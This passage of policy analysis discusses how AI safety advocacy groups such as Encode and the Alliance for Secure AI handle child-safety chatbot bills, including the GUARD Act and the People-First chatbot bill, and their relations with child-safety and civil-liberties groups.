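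An AI safety group would take a greater risk than Fight for the Future by opposing a child-safety bill, because it relies on child-safety groups for witnesses and introductions to legislators, and Fight for the Future does not. If Encode publicly opposed the GUARD Act, it would oppose a bill that Megan Garcia and Adam Raine's parents have asked Congress to pass. No AI safety group appears to have publicly opposed the act. A group could limit the damage by opposing only a particular provision, such as keeping ID data for years, and explaining what it would accept instead.

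The Alliance for Secure AI has found a way to support child-safety groups with less strain on its relations with civil-liberties groups. It testified in Maryland for the People-First chatbot bill, which EPIC helped write and bereaved parents support, and it endorsed the federal version. The Alliance's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said the approach would hold companies to account while making their responsibilities clearer. But the People-First bill has made little progress, while the GUARD Act has cleared its Senate committee. Partners who want a law soon may ask the Alliance to support the GUARD Act too.
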